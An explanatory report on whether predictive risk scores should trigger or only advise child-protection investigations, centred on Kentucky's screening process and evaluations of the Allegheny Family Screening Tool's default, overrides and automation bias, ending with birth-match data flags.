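# Should a risk score start a child-protection investigation, or only advise the caseworker?

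## How does a report become an investigation, and where can a risk score act?

Child-protection agencies receive reports of child abuse and neglect, decide which ones to investigate, and can ask a court to remove a child from home. In the United States, states and counties run these public agencies, usually under the name Child Protective Services (CPS). They receive far more reports than they investigate. Over the past decade, some have begun to sort reports with predictive risk models, which use statistics to compute a risk score from records the agency already holds. Most agencies that use such a model show the score to the staff who decide. At a few, a high score makes an investigation the default, or a data match starts a check on a family before any person has made a decision. How much difference this makes depends on where in a case the score is used and what it triggers.

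### From the call to the court

A case starts with a referral, a report to the agency that someone may be abusing or neglecting a child. Professionals who meet children through their work made 70.9% of reports in 2023, according to the Children's Bureau's annual federal count, *Child Maltreatment 2023*. The law requires many of them to report a suspicion, and in Kentucky every adult has this duty (Downs and Barbee, 2025, *Understanding Overreporting in Public Schools*). People who fear liability for not reporting will report weak suspicions as well as strong ones, so the agency has to decide which reports to investigate.

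*Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) describes how one large county in the western United States decides which reports to investigate. A hotline worker takes the call and enters the referral. A supervisor reads it, sends emergencies, such as an infant locked in a car, straight to a duty caseworker or the police, and turns away calls that allege no maltreatment. Most of the rest go to a screening team of up to three caseworkers and a facilitator, who is a supervisor or administrator. Teams meet for an hour in the morning or the afternoon. For roughly a quarter of hotline calls, the supervisor decides with a colleague instead of a team.

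The screening decision determines whether an inquiry follows, and in principle it is a narrow legal question. North Carolina Department of Health and Human Services' *Intake Screening and Response Tool* (2025) allows county staff to intervene only when the allegation, if true, meets the legal definitions of maltreatment. Staff also screen out calls that give too little information to act on or that belong with another agency. The family usually doesn't know this is happening, and may never learn that someone called if the agency screens the referral out. A screened-out referral can still have an effect later. In the western county, Haim and Vaithianathan write, it can help qualify a new referral for a screening team.

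Once an agency screens a referral in, it sets a deadline for the first contact and, in many states, picks one of two tracks, investigation or assessment. An investigation usually means a home visit, often unannounced, and interviews with the child, the parents and people who know them. It ends in a finding on whether the allegation is substantiated. In an assessment, called an "alternative response" in federal statistics, the agency looks at the family's needs and refers the parents to services if they agree. An assessment produces no finding, and it cannot lead to the child's removal unless the agency moves the case to the investigation track. (North Carolina uses "assessment" for both tracks.) After either one, the agency may close the case, offer services or keep working with the family.

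Placement, the removal of a child into foster or other care, normally needs a judge's approval. According to the Kentucky Legislative Research Commission (2024), most of the 8,170 Kentucky children in out-of-home care in June 2024 had entered it after someone made a report, an investigation found serious safety concerns, and a petition went to court.

The number of cases falls quickly along this path. In the federal fiscal year that ended in September 2024, US agencies received an estimated 4.365 million referrals and screened in 47.1% of them, down from 57.6% in 2017. Those figures appear in Child Welfare Monitor's *Child maltreatment 2024 did abuse and neglect really decline* (2026), a blog post sceptical of the current push to reduce intervention. The total is an estimate because several states do not count the referrals they screen out. *The Nation’s Children* (2026), a factsheet from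 the Child Welfare League of America, gives 4,087,496, which is probably the count before adding an estimate for those states. About 2.06 million reports led to an investigation or an assessment. Agencies confirmed 532,228 of the children in those reports (15.8%) as victims, roughly two-thirds of them for neglect, and did not substantiate the allegation for 56.2%. In the same year, 170,955 children entered foster care.

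An unsubstantiated report is weak evidence that nothing happened. Child Welfare Monitor cites research finding that a hotline report predicts later reports almost as well as a substantiated report does. The rate of confirmed victims also ranges from 1.2 per 1,000 children in New Jersey to 15.4 in Maine, a gap too large to be explained by differences in parenting alone. Definitions, standards of proof and screening habits also affect the rate. These problems affect any model trained on such records.

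In England, local authorities provide help to a "child in need" under section 17 of the Children Act 1989, mostly with the parents' agreement. Under section 47, they must make enquiries once they have reasonable cause to suspect that a child is suffering, or is likely to suffer, significant harm. The English threshold therefore explicitly includes a forecast, while US statutes generally refer to conduct that harms a child or creates a substantial risk of imminent harm. The English enquiry can lead to a conference of professionals, who decide whether the child needs a protection plan, but it does not end in a US-style finding against a named parent.

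### Screening by people: Kentucky

In December 2025 a committee of the Kentucky legislature asked its staff to describe how the state screens reports. The Kentucky Legislative Research Commission's *Screening Of Child Maltreatment Claims In Kentucky*, adopted in October 2026, sets out the process. A report must meet criteria on the child's age, whether the department can locate the child, the role of a caretaker and the type of maltreatment. Staff use an intake tool from Structured Decision Making (SDM), a widely used set of standard forms. Some calls are automatically screened out near the start, and others go to a response that involves no investigation. For the rest, the tool generates a screening recommendation from the allegations that staff record. Consultation comes before the final decision, and a similar sequence determines how fast someone must respond.

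Kentucky's automated recommendation at intake is based on what the caller alleges, so it doesn't need a forecast.

Kentucky investigated 58,778 reports in 2025 and did not investigate about 61,500, according to Focal News' *Kentucky Child Welfare Screen-Outs Leave Kids at Risk, Records Show* (2026), which takes the figures from the legislature's study. Of the reports not investigated, 33,827 did not meet the criteria and 27,695 were labeled as involving a family that needed resources. The share investigated, 49%, is close to the national screen-in rate.

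Some decisions to screen out a report look badly wrong in hindsight. *Kentucky officials missed chances to help a Louisville girl* (Ladd, 2026) describes an eight-year-old who weighed 22 pounds when first responders found her in November 2023. A year earlier, the state had screened out a report that she had had infections and that nobody was bathing her properly. Focal News found earlier screened-out reports in 79 of the child deaths and near-deaths that a state panel reviewed in 2024, and in 63 of those it reviewed in 2025.

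These counts show that screeners miss children who go on to suffer serious harm. They cannot show how often this happens, because the panel reviews only deaths and near-deaths, not the tens of thousands of screened-out reports each year after which nothing comparable happened. A home visit does not guarantee safety either. In one case in the files, a five-month-old died in May 2022 while sleeping in a bed with two adults and a sibling. The state had screened out a report about the household some months earlier, but a caseworker had visited the home a month before the death and judged the baby's sleeping arrangement appropriate.

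Staffing is part of the explanation. The review panel warned in 2016 that "the process for screening out cases may also serve to control workload". Kentucky law limits caseloads to 25 cases per worker, but the average in June 2026 was 30. If a risk score leads to more investigations, the same workers will have to handle them.

The Kentucky Legislative Research Commission also reviews common critiques of the intake process, including that the screening criteria are narrower than the statute, that staff do not link repeated reports about the same family, and that neglect screening does not distinguish neglect from poverty. A predictive model would plausibly help staff link repeated reports, since its only input is the family's history. It would not fix criteria that are too narrow, and it could worsen the confusion of neglect with poverty if much of that history comes from services that poor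 families use.

### Three ways to judge risk

Without a risk-assessment tool, a screener reads the referral, looks up what the agency knows about the family and forms a view. Teams tend to predict better than individuals, which is one reason for the western county's team meetings. Unaided judgement is most often criticised as inconsistent. *Developing Predictive Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (Vaithianathan, Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues, 2017) gives an example from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where hotline staff could already look up records on mental health, drug treatment and homelessness services for everyone named in a call. A father's recent trouble with the law might lead a screener to investigate one referral, but the screener might ignore the same fact in the next. Staff didn't have time to read all the records, and they had no agreed way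 to weigh them.

With an actuarial tool, a worker answers standard questions about the family, and each answer adds or subtracts points according to weights fixed in advance. SDM's risk assessment works this way. Haim and Vaithianathan call SDM the most common system now in use, with forms for decisions from intake to the return of a child home. They note as a weakness that states and counties mostly share one set of weights that nobody has checked against local families. The SDM form that Kentucky and North Carolina use at the hotline is instead a checklist of legal criteria. It helps the worker decide whether the allegation counts as maltreatment, but does not estimate what will happen to the child.

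A predictive risk model is also actuarial, but a computer fills in the information from the agency's records on the children, parents and alleged perpetrator. The screener only has to enter who is involved. Haim and Vaithianathan argue that this leaves less room for subjective assertions and mistakes. (Vaithianathan led the team that built Allegheny's model, so she is not neutral.) Their claim is right about the current worker but less convincing about the data, because records of past referrals and placements largely reflect earlier people's judgements.

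The important limitation of the western county's model is that it does not use the facts of the current allegation. Its developers concede that its predictions therefore do not fully match the legal standard for screening. The legal test is whether this allegation, if true, is maltreatment, while the score is based on how children with similar records have fared. If a teacher reports a child with a fresh burn and the agency has never heard of the family, the score may well be low, while a vague complaint about a family with a long agency record can get a high one.

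### From old records to a score of 1 to 20

Developers build a model from several years of past referrals. For each child, they record what the agency's systems held on the day of the call and what happened afterwards. The Allegheny team followed children for two years and looked at re-referral (another report) and placement.

The choice of outcome is harder than it sounds. What developers would like to predict is harm to a child if nobody steps in. Vaithianathan and colleagues call this latent risk, and they explain that no agency has data on it, because the agency investigated about half of the children and those investigations changed what happened next. Allegheny's figures for 2010 to 2014 show how much depends on the substitute:

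| Screening decision | Re-referred within two years | Placed within two years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Screened in | 45% | 13% |
| Screened out | 53% | 5% |

Children whom staff had screened out were re-referred more often than those screened in, but were placed in care much less often. Neither rate measures harm directly, because a re-referral happens when a neighbour or teacher decides to call, and a placement happens when an agency and a court decide to remove the child. Screening a child in can also lead to placement, so part of the gap between 13% and 5% may be an effect of the screening decision itself. To address this, the Allegheny team made the predictions conditional on the earlier screening decision. This keeps the two groups separate, but it does not make placement a measure of harm.

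Next comes the fitting. One method the Allegheny team used was probit regression. It gives each fact in the record a weight, adds up the weights that apply to a child, and converts the sum into a probability:

p = Φ(b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₙxₙ)

Each x is a fact, such as the number of earlier referrals. Each b is the weight that best fits the past cases, and b₀ is the starting point for a child with none of the listed facts. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1.

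In an invented example, b₀ is −1.8, so a child with an empty record has a predicted chance of placement of about 3.6%. Each earlier referral adds 0.2, and a parent's recent jail record adds 0.3. A child with two earlier referrals and a parent recently in jail gets −1.8 + 0.4 + 0.3 = −1.1, which gives a probability of about 13.6%. The sum is the same whether or not the earlier referrals had any substance. Even if the agency screened both of them out, they can still raise the score, provided the developers included screened-out referrals in the model and the fitted weight is positive.

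Developers then test the model on past referrals that they did not use to fit it. The usual measure is the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that the model gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen child who had the outcome than to a randomly chosen child who did not. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

The last step turns the probability into the number that staff see. A common method is to rank past referrals from lowest to highest predicted probability and divide them into twenty equal bands. If the child above has a higher probability than 84% of past referrals, she falls in the seventeenth band and her score is 17. When a referral names several children, the agency needs another rule to get one score for the family, such as using the highest child's score.

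A score built this way is a rank. A 20 means that the child is in the top twentieth of referred children, but if the outcome is rare, most children with a 20 may never experience it. A threshold also fixes a workload. As long as new referrals resemble the old ones, acting on scores of 19 and 20 means acting on about a tenth of referrals, whether the number of children in danger is larger or smaller than that.

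### Four levels of automation

The same score can do very different amounts of work, depending on the rule that an agency attaches to it.

| Level | What the score does | If no person acts on it | Has anyone reported the family? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Shown | Appears beside the referral as advice | No inquiry starts because of the score | Yes |
| 2. Default | Preselects an inquiry, which a person can override | The inquiry goes ahead | Yes |
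| 3. Trigger after a report | Opens an inquiry before any person decides | The inquiry is already open | Yes |
| 4. Trigger without a report | Opens an inquiry from data alone | The inquiry is already open | No |

The western county is at level 1. Its score supports the screening team, which can ignore it. Allegheny County's tool reaches level 2 for its highest scores. At level 2 a worker needs a reason not to investigate, rather than a reason to investigate as at level 1. At level 3 she can use her judgement only after the investigation has begun, and the most she can do then is close it. In practice levels 2 and 3 can be hard to tell apart. If an override needs a supervisor's signature and a written justification, and workers have thirty cases each, few will ask for one.

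At level 4, there is no referral either. Without an allegation, there is nothing to compare with the legal definitions, and the data are the only grounds for starting an investigation.

Automatic rules are old, and most involve no statistics. In 2015, 17% of reports in Allegheny County alleged abuse or neglect of a kind that Pennsylvania law sends straight to investigation, with no decision by local screeners. From 2019 to 2023, Nebraska accepted every report from a medical professional about a child aged five or under. Such rules depend on the seriousness of the allegation, who is calling, or how vulnerable the child is. Allegheny also adopted a rule based on the family's record. A fourth referral within two years, with no earlier investigation, leads to a "field screen", a check on the child's safety before the county decides whether to investigate. This rule is already close to level 3,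 but it uses a count of referrals instead of a model. Its advantage over a model is that it can be explained to a parent in one sentence.

How much a trigger matters also depends on what it starts. The mildest response is an offer of help, such as a nurse's visit or a childcare place, which the family can turn down. In an internal review, staff look at the file again and don't have to tell the family. In the western county, a new referral qualifies for review by the screening team if there were two or more screened-out referrals in the past twelve months. Kentucky says its information system now sends staff urgent alerts when new risk data appears on an open case. In an assessment, a caseworker becomes involved with the family but doesn't make a finding. An investigation can end in a finding against a parent and can be the first step towards a petition for removal.

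The level does not determine how intrusive the response is. A level 4 flag that produces a letter offering a nurse's visit, though no person chose the family and nobody reported it, intrudes less than a level 2 default that sends an investigator. Whether a milder start stays mild depends on the rules about what may follow it. An agency can move an assessment to the investigation track, and an offer of help is not really optional if staff may treat a parent's refusal as a warning sign.

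## What happens when a high score makes investigation the default?

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, has used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool at its child-maltreatment hotline since August 2016. For most referrals, staff see a score and decide whether to investigate. For the highest scores, the county's software preselects an investigation, which goes ahead unless a supervisor overrides it. The county has published several evaluations and let outside researchers use its data, so there is unusually good evidence on what changes when a score sets the default.

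### Which referrals the tool can affect

Pennsylvania law divides referrals into two types. The county must investigate allegations of child abuse, including physical and sexual abuse, and an investigation can put a person on the state's register of perpetrators. All other referrals, such as those for neglect, truancy or a parent's drug use, are "general protective services" (GPS) referrals, which the county may investigate or screen out. In 2017, 79% of referrals were GPS referrals, according to Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019).

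The default applies only to general protective services (GPS) referrals, which the law allows the county not to investigate. The county investigates the most serious allegations whatever the score. A GPS investigation cannot put a parent on the register, but it can lead the county to open a case on the family, and some of these children later enter care.

When a call comes in, a screener takes the details, adds other members of the household, checks the names against the county's data warehouse and runs the tool. The tool scores every child on the referral from 1 to 20, and the family is given the highest score. The screener then recommends a decision and a supervisor makes it. The highest-scoring child may not be the one the caller was worried about, so a report that a fourteen-year-old is skipping school could lead to a default investigation because of a toddler sibling's score.

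The Allegheny County Department of Human Services stresses in *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (April 2024) that the investigator never sees the score. This important limit means that a wrong score can send a caseworker to a family's door but should not affect what the caseworker concludes there.

### What the tool predicts

Version 1 ran until November 2018 and combined two models, one predicting placement within two years and the other predicting whether screened-out children would be re-referred. Staff saw only the highest score that either model gave to any child on the referral.

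In version 2, the county dropped the second model, which predicted re-referral, and the tool has since predicted only placement. *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues, 2019) gives three reasons. A high re-referral score could simply reflect a custody dispute in which people kept calling about the same issue. Black children were also more over-represented among referrals than at any later stage, so a model that predicted referrals would carry that disparity into its scores. Finally, when the developers compared both scores with hospital records of injuries, the re-referral score added nothing to the placement score.

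Version 2 also added birth records and the type of allegation, and dropped records of public benefits, which no longer matched the data behind version 1. Allegheny's score is now closer to the question screeners have to answer than the score from the western county's model, which ignores the current allegation. But the allegation is only one of many groups of predictors, and a long family record can outweigh it.

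Version 1 used logistic regression, a close relative of the probit formula described earlier. Version 2 uses LASSO, a form of regression that also decides which facts to leave out. It picks the weights b that minimise

−log L(b) + λ(|b₁| + |b₂| + … + |bₙ|)

L(b) measures how well the weights fit past cases, so the first term falls as the fit improves. The second term adds a penalty of λ for every unit of weight. A fact gets a weight of exactly zero if it improves the fit by less than the penalty on its weight. The method kept 126 of the 451 candidate variables. In July 2019 the county launched another version with new data and re-estimated weights.

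Version 2 had an area under the ROC curve of 0.76 on referrals that the developers had held back for testing. They had reported 0.77 to 0.78 for version 1, but Vaithianathan and colleagues concede that this was too high. Some siblings were split between the training and test data, so the model was tested on some of the same families it was trained on.

Because placement is partly the agency's own decision, the developers also linked referrals to records from Pittsburgh's children's hospital. The odds of hospital treatment for an injury were 1.73 times as high after a high-risk referral as after other referrals. The ratio was 1.46 for injuries from abuse and 1.23 for cancer, which the developers used as a check because maltreatment does not cause it. The difference for cancer could be due to chance. These figures do not fully support Vaithianathan and colleagues' conclusion that the tool picks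 out children at risk of abuse-related injury only. The ratio was lower for abusive injuries than for injuries in general. Among non-Black children, the cancer ratio was 1.68, too large to attribute to chance by the usual standard, so something other than maltreatment also links high scores to hospital records.

### From "mandatory" to default

At launch, the county called a placement score of 18 or more a "mandatory" screen-in, although supervisors could override it. Hornby Zeller Associates' *Allegheny County Predictive Risk Modeling Tool Implementation* (2018), an evaluation the county commissioned, reports that before the launch one administrator worried that staff would have to screen in calls because of the score, even when nothing the caller said suggested a need to.

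The present design dates from version 2. For the highest scores the screen no longer shows a number, only the words "High-Risk Protocol", with the decision already set to screen in. To change it, a supervisor must override the default and justify this in writing. Vaithianathan and colleagues call the arrangement a "nudge". The county later added a matching default for the lowest scores, and in October 2019 it widened the group that this covers. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services described the rules in April 2024 as follows:

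| Score | Ages of children | What the screener sees | Default |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 18–20 | At least one under 16 | "High-Risk Protocol" | Screen in |
| 1–12 | All 7 or older | "Low-Risk Protocol" | Screen out |
| Any other combination | | The score | None |

The 2019 documentation gives the age limit as 16 or younger, but the on-screen message it reproduces reads "under age 16". A more important uncertainty is whether the thresholds in the 2024 rules still apply. The county's undated web page, Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, presents the tool as in use but gives no thresholds.

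The high-risk default affects more families than the score range suggests. Scores of 18 to 20, the top three of twenty bands, should cover 15% of children, yet 24% of referrals fell under the high-risk protocol in 2019. Much of the difference probably arises because each family receives the score of its highest-scoring child, so a family with more children has more chances of scoring 18 or above.

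### How often staff overrode it

Two figures for how often staff followed the early "mandatory" rule appear to conflict. According to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services, Chouldechova and colleagues (2018) found that supervisors overrode about a quarter of mandatory screen-ins. But in its 2019 summary, the department reported a "concurrence rate" of 61% for December 2016 to November 2018, which means that staff did not follow the rule in 39% of cases.

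The county does not explain the gap. The 2018 paper must cover a shorter period, since it came out before the county's two years ended. The two counts may also differ in how they treat families who already had an open case or investigation. Until September 2017, staff usually screened out new referrals on these families because a caseworker was already involved. These families also tended to score high, and one screener told Hornby Zeller Associates that "active cases are always high or mandatory". If the county's 61% includes them and the paper's figure does not, the county's rate of agreement would look lower.

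This probably explains only part of the gap. Suppose that staff followed the flag for three-quarters of other families throughout the two years, and that until September 2017 they screened out every flagged referral on an active family. Active families would then have had to make up about half of all flagged referrals in the first nine months to bring the two-year average down to 61%. Just before the launch, they made up about 13% of GPS cases. Their share of flagged referrals was presumably higher, but half seems too much. The safest reading is that staff overrode between a quarter and two-fifths of "mandatory" screen-ins.

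Staff overrode the default less often after it was redesigned. In *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County*, Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince (2023) report that staff screened out 18% of the high-risk cases that came in after October 2019 and screened in 19% of the low-risk cases, against the default. Part of this drop in overrides is due to an earlier policy change. In July 2019, the county began investigating nearly every new referral on an active family, which by itself would make staff appear to agree with the tool more often.

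### What changed when the county introduced the default

Jeremy Goldhaber-Fiebert of Stanford University has evaluated the tool twice for the county. The first evaluation compared about 31,000 children referred in the 19 months before the launch with about 34,000 referred under version 1. The tool changed which children were investigated without increasing the overall share investigated. A larger share of the investigated children went on to have a case opened, or to have another referral within two months if the county did not open one. There was no sign that individual screeners had become more consistent, one of the county's aims, but the test covered only 11 screeners and could have missed any change that was not very large.

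The second evaluation is more useful here because it covers the redesigned default. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince compared GPS referrals from January 2015 to July 2016, before any tool was in use, with those from the year after October 27, 2019. Their report gives more than one end date for the later period, but only October 2020 leaves time for the six-month follow-up. They grouped referrals made within 14 days of one another into a single episode and counted it once for each child, which gave 31,379 cases before and 20,114 after. They scored the earlier cases with the newer model to compare children with similar scores, and adjusted for age, race, sex, past referrals, active cases and the time of year.

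The adjusted share of cases that staff screened in hardly changed overall, from 46.6% to 48.3%. The breakdown by risk group shows much larger movements:

| Risk group | Before any tool | With the tool | Change in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low-risk protocol (default: screen out) | 33.0% | 25.5% | −7.4 |
| Low score, no default | 33.6% | 29.0% | −4.6 |
| Medium score, no default | 44.6% | 40.8% | −3.9 |
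| High score, no default | 52.8% | 51.6% | −1.2 |
| High-risk protocol (default: screen in) | 55.8% | 77.2% | +21.4 |

The last two rows are the best evidence from Allegheny that a default affects screening decisions in a way that a displayed score alone does not. In the "high score" group, staff saw scores of mostly 15 to 17 and screened in no more of these children than before. The small drop could be chance. In the next group up, where the software preselected an investigation, the rate rose by 21 points. This is not a clean experiment, because the second group also had higher scores, and staff might have screened in more of those children after seeing a 19 even without the default. Still, if the score alone explained the rise, the high-score group should have shown at least some increase.

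It is less clear whether the additional investigations found families who needed help. Among high-risk children whom the county investigated, the raw share accepted for services rose slightly, from 48% to 51%, but the adjusted share fell from 48.5% to 38.7%. The adjusted share also fell in every other group, and by almost the same proportion for abuse referrals, where the score plays no part in the decision to investigate. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince write that other changes in policy and practice may explain at least part of the fall, but they could not establish which.

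After an investigation, the adjusted share of children removed from home within 180 days fell by about a third, from 8.0% to 5.3% for GPS referrals and from 4.4% to 2.9% for abuse referrals. The evaluators again write that other changes may explain at least part of the decline. They are more willing to credit the tool for the drop, from 6.5% to 3.8%, in the share of screened-out children who had a new referral within 180 days that led to services.

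Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince give two caveats. First, they could not fully separate the tool's effects from those of the policy changes that came with it. These included new rules on active families and on which homes staff had to visit before deciding, and the removal of the field screen after a fourth referral without an investigation. Second, the COVID-19 pandemic began less than five months into the newer period, closed schools, reduced the number of referrals and disrupted services. The evaluators adjusted for the date but say it is impossible to know what would have happened otherwise. They conclude that the tool and policy changes together "modestly improved a range of outcomes" and modestly narrowed racial gaps. Their design cannot support a stronger claim, and randomised trials of similar tools come from elsewhere, notably Colorado.

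### Were the overrides good decisions?

The evaluation also contains figures on what happened after staff went against a default. It presents them without adjustment, as part of larger tables:

| Default and decision | Cases | Another referral within 180 days | Placed within 180 days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High-risk, investigated | 4,185 | 39.6% | 9.3% |
| High-risk, overridden | 928 | 36.4% | 2.8% |
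| Low-risk, screened out | 1,402 | 17.3% | 0.3% |
| Low-risk, overridden | 339 | 18.6% | 2.7% |

The placement and re-referral figures don't show whether supervisors were good at deciding when to override the default and screen out a high-risk child. The high-risk children they screened out were less than a third as likely to enter care as those they investigated, which could reflect good judgment. But an investigation is the usual route to placement, so screening a child out lowers the chance of placement in the next six months even if the child is in danger. People reported the two groups again at nearly the same rate, which makes the overrides look close to random, but a new referral is also a poor measure of harm.

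Staff decisions to override the low-risk default are easier to defend. Of the 339 cases that staff investigated against the default, 16% led to services. Following the default would have left those cases, about 54 in a year, uninvestigated. The investigators did not have the score, so their finding of need was independent of it.

### Automation bias and the effect of a default

Some people stop using automated advice after they have seen it fail, which researchers call algorithm aversion. Others make the opposite mistake, automation bias, and follow the advice even though they have information that shows it is wrong. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) divides automation bias into two kinds of error. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it, which at a hotline would leave a child in danger without a visit.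 In an error of commission, a person acts on a false flag, which would send an investigator to a family for no good reason.

Much of the research on automation bias comes from aircraft cockpits and medical diagnosis, where a person could in principle find the right answer. Algorithm aversion is more common in forecasting, where everyone is sometimes wrong. Hotline screening combines the two kinds of judgment, since staff use a forecast to help them judge a current allegation. Time pressure and complex tasks make over-reliance more likely, and both are present at the hotline, where staff make more than 80 screening decisions a day between them.

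A default adds to this in ways that a displayed number does not. The investigation goes ahead unless someone stops it. The supervisor also has less information, because the protocol replaces the number with a label that is the same for an 18 and a 20. Only an override requires a written justification, and this is the main extra work, since supervisors in Allegheny sign off on every decision anyway. The justification also records who decided to leave a high-risk child without a visit. If the child is later seriously harmed, that supervisor will probably have to account for the decision, while a supervisor who accepts the default and sends an investigator to a family with no problem is unlikely to be questioned.

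The county built in one protection. Screeners must record their own ratings of risk and safety before they see the score, so they form a view before the tool can influence it. The software then locks those ratings, which a staff member complained about to Hornby Zeller Associates. Chouldechova and colleagues found that, at least in the early period, decisions followed the screeners' own ratings more closely than the score.

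### When the tool displayed the wrong scores

An error in the first year allowed a more direct test. Some of the tool's database queries wrongly returned zeros, so a parent with a record could look like a parent without one. As a result, the tool displayed some scores that were too low and others that were too high, though most were close to the correct score. Staff did not know about the problem, but they could still look up the correct underlying records.

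De-Arteaga and colleagues first reported that staff were less likely to follow the tool when the score was wrong, even when an override needed a supervisor's approval. The same researchers, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, reanalysed the data with more robust methods in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2022). They used 12,680 referrals from before the tool's launch and 10,946 from August 2016 to December 2017. They left out abuse referrals that by law must be investigated, and referrals for families already under investigation. For each referral in the later group, they had both the score that staff saw and a corrected score calculated afterwards.

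Staff coped well with scores that were too low. The odds that they would screen in these referrals were about 1.7 times as high as for referrals with the same corrected score and no error. The county was also more likely to offer services or reopen a case when these referrals were screened in. Staff would have screened in fewer of them if they had simply trusted the displayed score, so they evidently used the caller's account or the records to find information that the score did not reflect.

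The study also has 41 cases in which the tool wrongly displayed a "mandatory" flag, which are a closer test of the default but a small sample. The odds of staff screening in these referrals were about 2.4 times those for similar referrals without a flag, but the p-value was 0.02, above the researchers' threshold of 0.01. Investigations of wrongly flagged families also seemed less likely to lead to services. Fogliato and colleagues say this hints at automation bias, but that the sample is too small to be sure.

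The study therefore supports human discretion mainly as a guard against errors of omission. The county reads it as showing that staff do not rely too much on the tool, which is fair for displayed scores. But the limited evidence on false flags suggests that staff do rely too much on the tool in those cases, and these errors matter most to a family facing a default investigation.

After the launch, staff screened in about 77% of referrals whose corrected score was high enough for a flag, up from 65% before. The rate was the same whether or not the error had hidden the flag, so the rise in that first year did not depend on the flag itself, which complicates the case against defaults. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that the displayed scores were usually still high enough to alert staff, and that staff may have learned from the tool to pay more attention to family history in general. That first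 flag was also weaker than the later default, which preselected the decision and required a written reason to change it.

The researchers add that the errors were not random, so the misjudged families may have differed from others in ways the data do not show. They also note that many of the screeners had learned the job without a tool and knew how to read the raw records. Staff who start after the tool is introduced may never learn to do this.

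### What screeners said about disagreeing with the tool

In early surveys, screeners were polite about the tool but not enthusiastic. Eighteen answered the second survey by Hornby Zeller Associates, a few months after the launch. Of these, 94% said they understood what the score predicted, but only half were confident that it assessed risk accurately. Most had occasionally seen a score that looked wrong. Half of the group said they would tell a supervisor when that happened, and three said they would go back to the records. When a score was high, more than 60% rarely or never searched the records further, usually because they had already searched them.

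Kawakami and colleagues (2022) later observed and interviewed screeners in Allegheny. According to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' summary of the study, screeners used the details of an allegation to work out what was happening in the family, which helped them decide whether to rely on the score. Overrides are supposed to protect this kind of judgement. But some screeners said they felt pressure to follow the tool's recommendations, or were reluctant to do the extra work required to disagree. They also felt that their feedback on the tool counted for little.

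Screeners did not know which facts went into the score or how much each one counted. Some reran the tool with slightly different data to see what would change, and one asked a researcher to explain it. It is hard for a supervisor to justify overriding a score without knowing the reasons for it. For example, a supervisor who knows that a score of 19 comes mostly from a parent's old jail record can judge whether that record still matters, which isn't possible if the screen shows only "High-Risk Protocol".

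The interviews suggest that staff had doubts about more than the 18% of high-risk cases they screened out. The interviews cannot show how often pressure changed a decision, but the override rates show that staff did not always give in to it.

### Overrides also depend on how busy the county is

A supervisor may override a default for reasons unrelated to the family. *Human-Artificial Intelligence Teaming and Effects of System Workload*, an undated draft anonymized for peer review, examines 40,647 referrals from an unnamed county in the northeastern United States whose rules and documents match Allegheny's. The researchers counted a decision as a deviation if staff screened out a referral with a score of 15 or more, or screened in one with a lower score. Staff deviated 36% of the time by this measure, but most of these referrals carried no default, so the figure is not an override rate.

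The more open cases the county had, the fewer referrals staff screened in, even after the researchers adjusted for the score, the allegation, the family and the individual screener. The county averaged about 1,900 open cases, with a standard deviation of about 170. On the draft's estimates, 170 more open cases would lower a referral's chance of an investigation from 50% to about 38%.

The researchers describe a U-shaped pattern in which staff depart from the tool most when they are least busy and when they are busiest. In quiet periods they take on more low-scoring referrals, and in busy periods they turn away more high-scoring ones. The published estimates support the quiet end of the pattern better than the busy end, because the bottom of the U falls at about 2,130 open cases, roughly the highest number in the data. Rounding in the published figures could move that point by several hundred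 cases in either direction. The researchers were still studying whether workload causes the deviations, so the pattern may partly reflect differences in the referrals that arrive at busy times.

They see this as people compensating for a gap in the tool, since the score doesn't account for how many caseworkers are free. That view is reasonable for the agency, because each investigation takes longer when more are open, and a default that ignored capacity could fill the queue with cases nobody has time to examine. It is less reassuring for a child or parent, because two families with the same score and the same allegation can get different decisions if one of the calls came in a busy month. An override made for this reason doesn't correct an error in the score. It also protects families least from investigation in quiet periods, when staff have time to investigate, and protects endangered children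 least in busy ones.

The county has had little ability to tell which overrides were sound. In April 2024, nearly eight years after the launch, its list of future tasks still included giving screeners feedback on which overrides improve their decisions and which make them worse.

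## Where do data flags already start a check on a family?

A few governments check on families nobody has reported. Several US states look for newborns whose parents have lost their rights to an earlier child, and South Korean officials visit thousands of homes because a child has missed school, check-ups or vaccinations. Allegheny's screening tool, by contrast, produces a score only after someone has called the hotline.

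Many of these programmes use a fixed matching rule, which flags everyone who meets a stated condition. Others use a predictive score and flag whoever scores highest. A parent can answer a flag from a fixed rule more easily. If an official comes because the records show no vaccinations, the parent can produce the vaccination card, but she can't do much about a score built from forty kinds of data.

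### Birth match in the United States

Birth match programmes compare new birth records with the names of parents who have killed or gravely abused a child, or whose parental rights a court has ended. Michigan law already required a court petition when a parent who had lost the rights to one child had another child and the agency judged the newborn to be at risk. But the agency learned of the birth only if somebody told it. The state then built a system that automatically matches the records, creates a complaint and sends it for investigation.

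Child Welfare Monitor's *birth match* counts five states with such a system and argues for more. It objects that a bill known as Benji's law would leave out warnings from relatives, such as a grandmother in Washington, D.C., who twice tried to alert the agency about a child. A match doesn't depend on someone calling the agency, so it can also find infants who have nobody looking out for them.

Child Welfare Monitor's *using child welfare data to learn from the past* (2022) explains that the five states define the risky parent differently. Minnesota's group is the broadest and includes everyone found to have committed "serious maltreatment", the highest of the state's four grades of severity. Texas looks back only two years, Maryland and Missouri ten, and Michigan and Minnesota as far as their records go. The states also differ on whether a match counts as an allegation of abuse or neglect,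 which would require a regular investigation.

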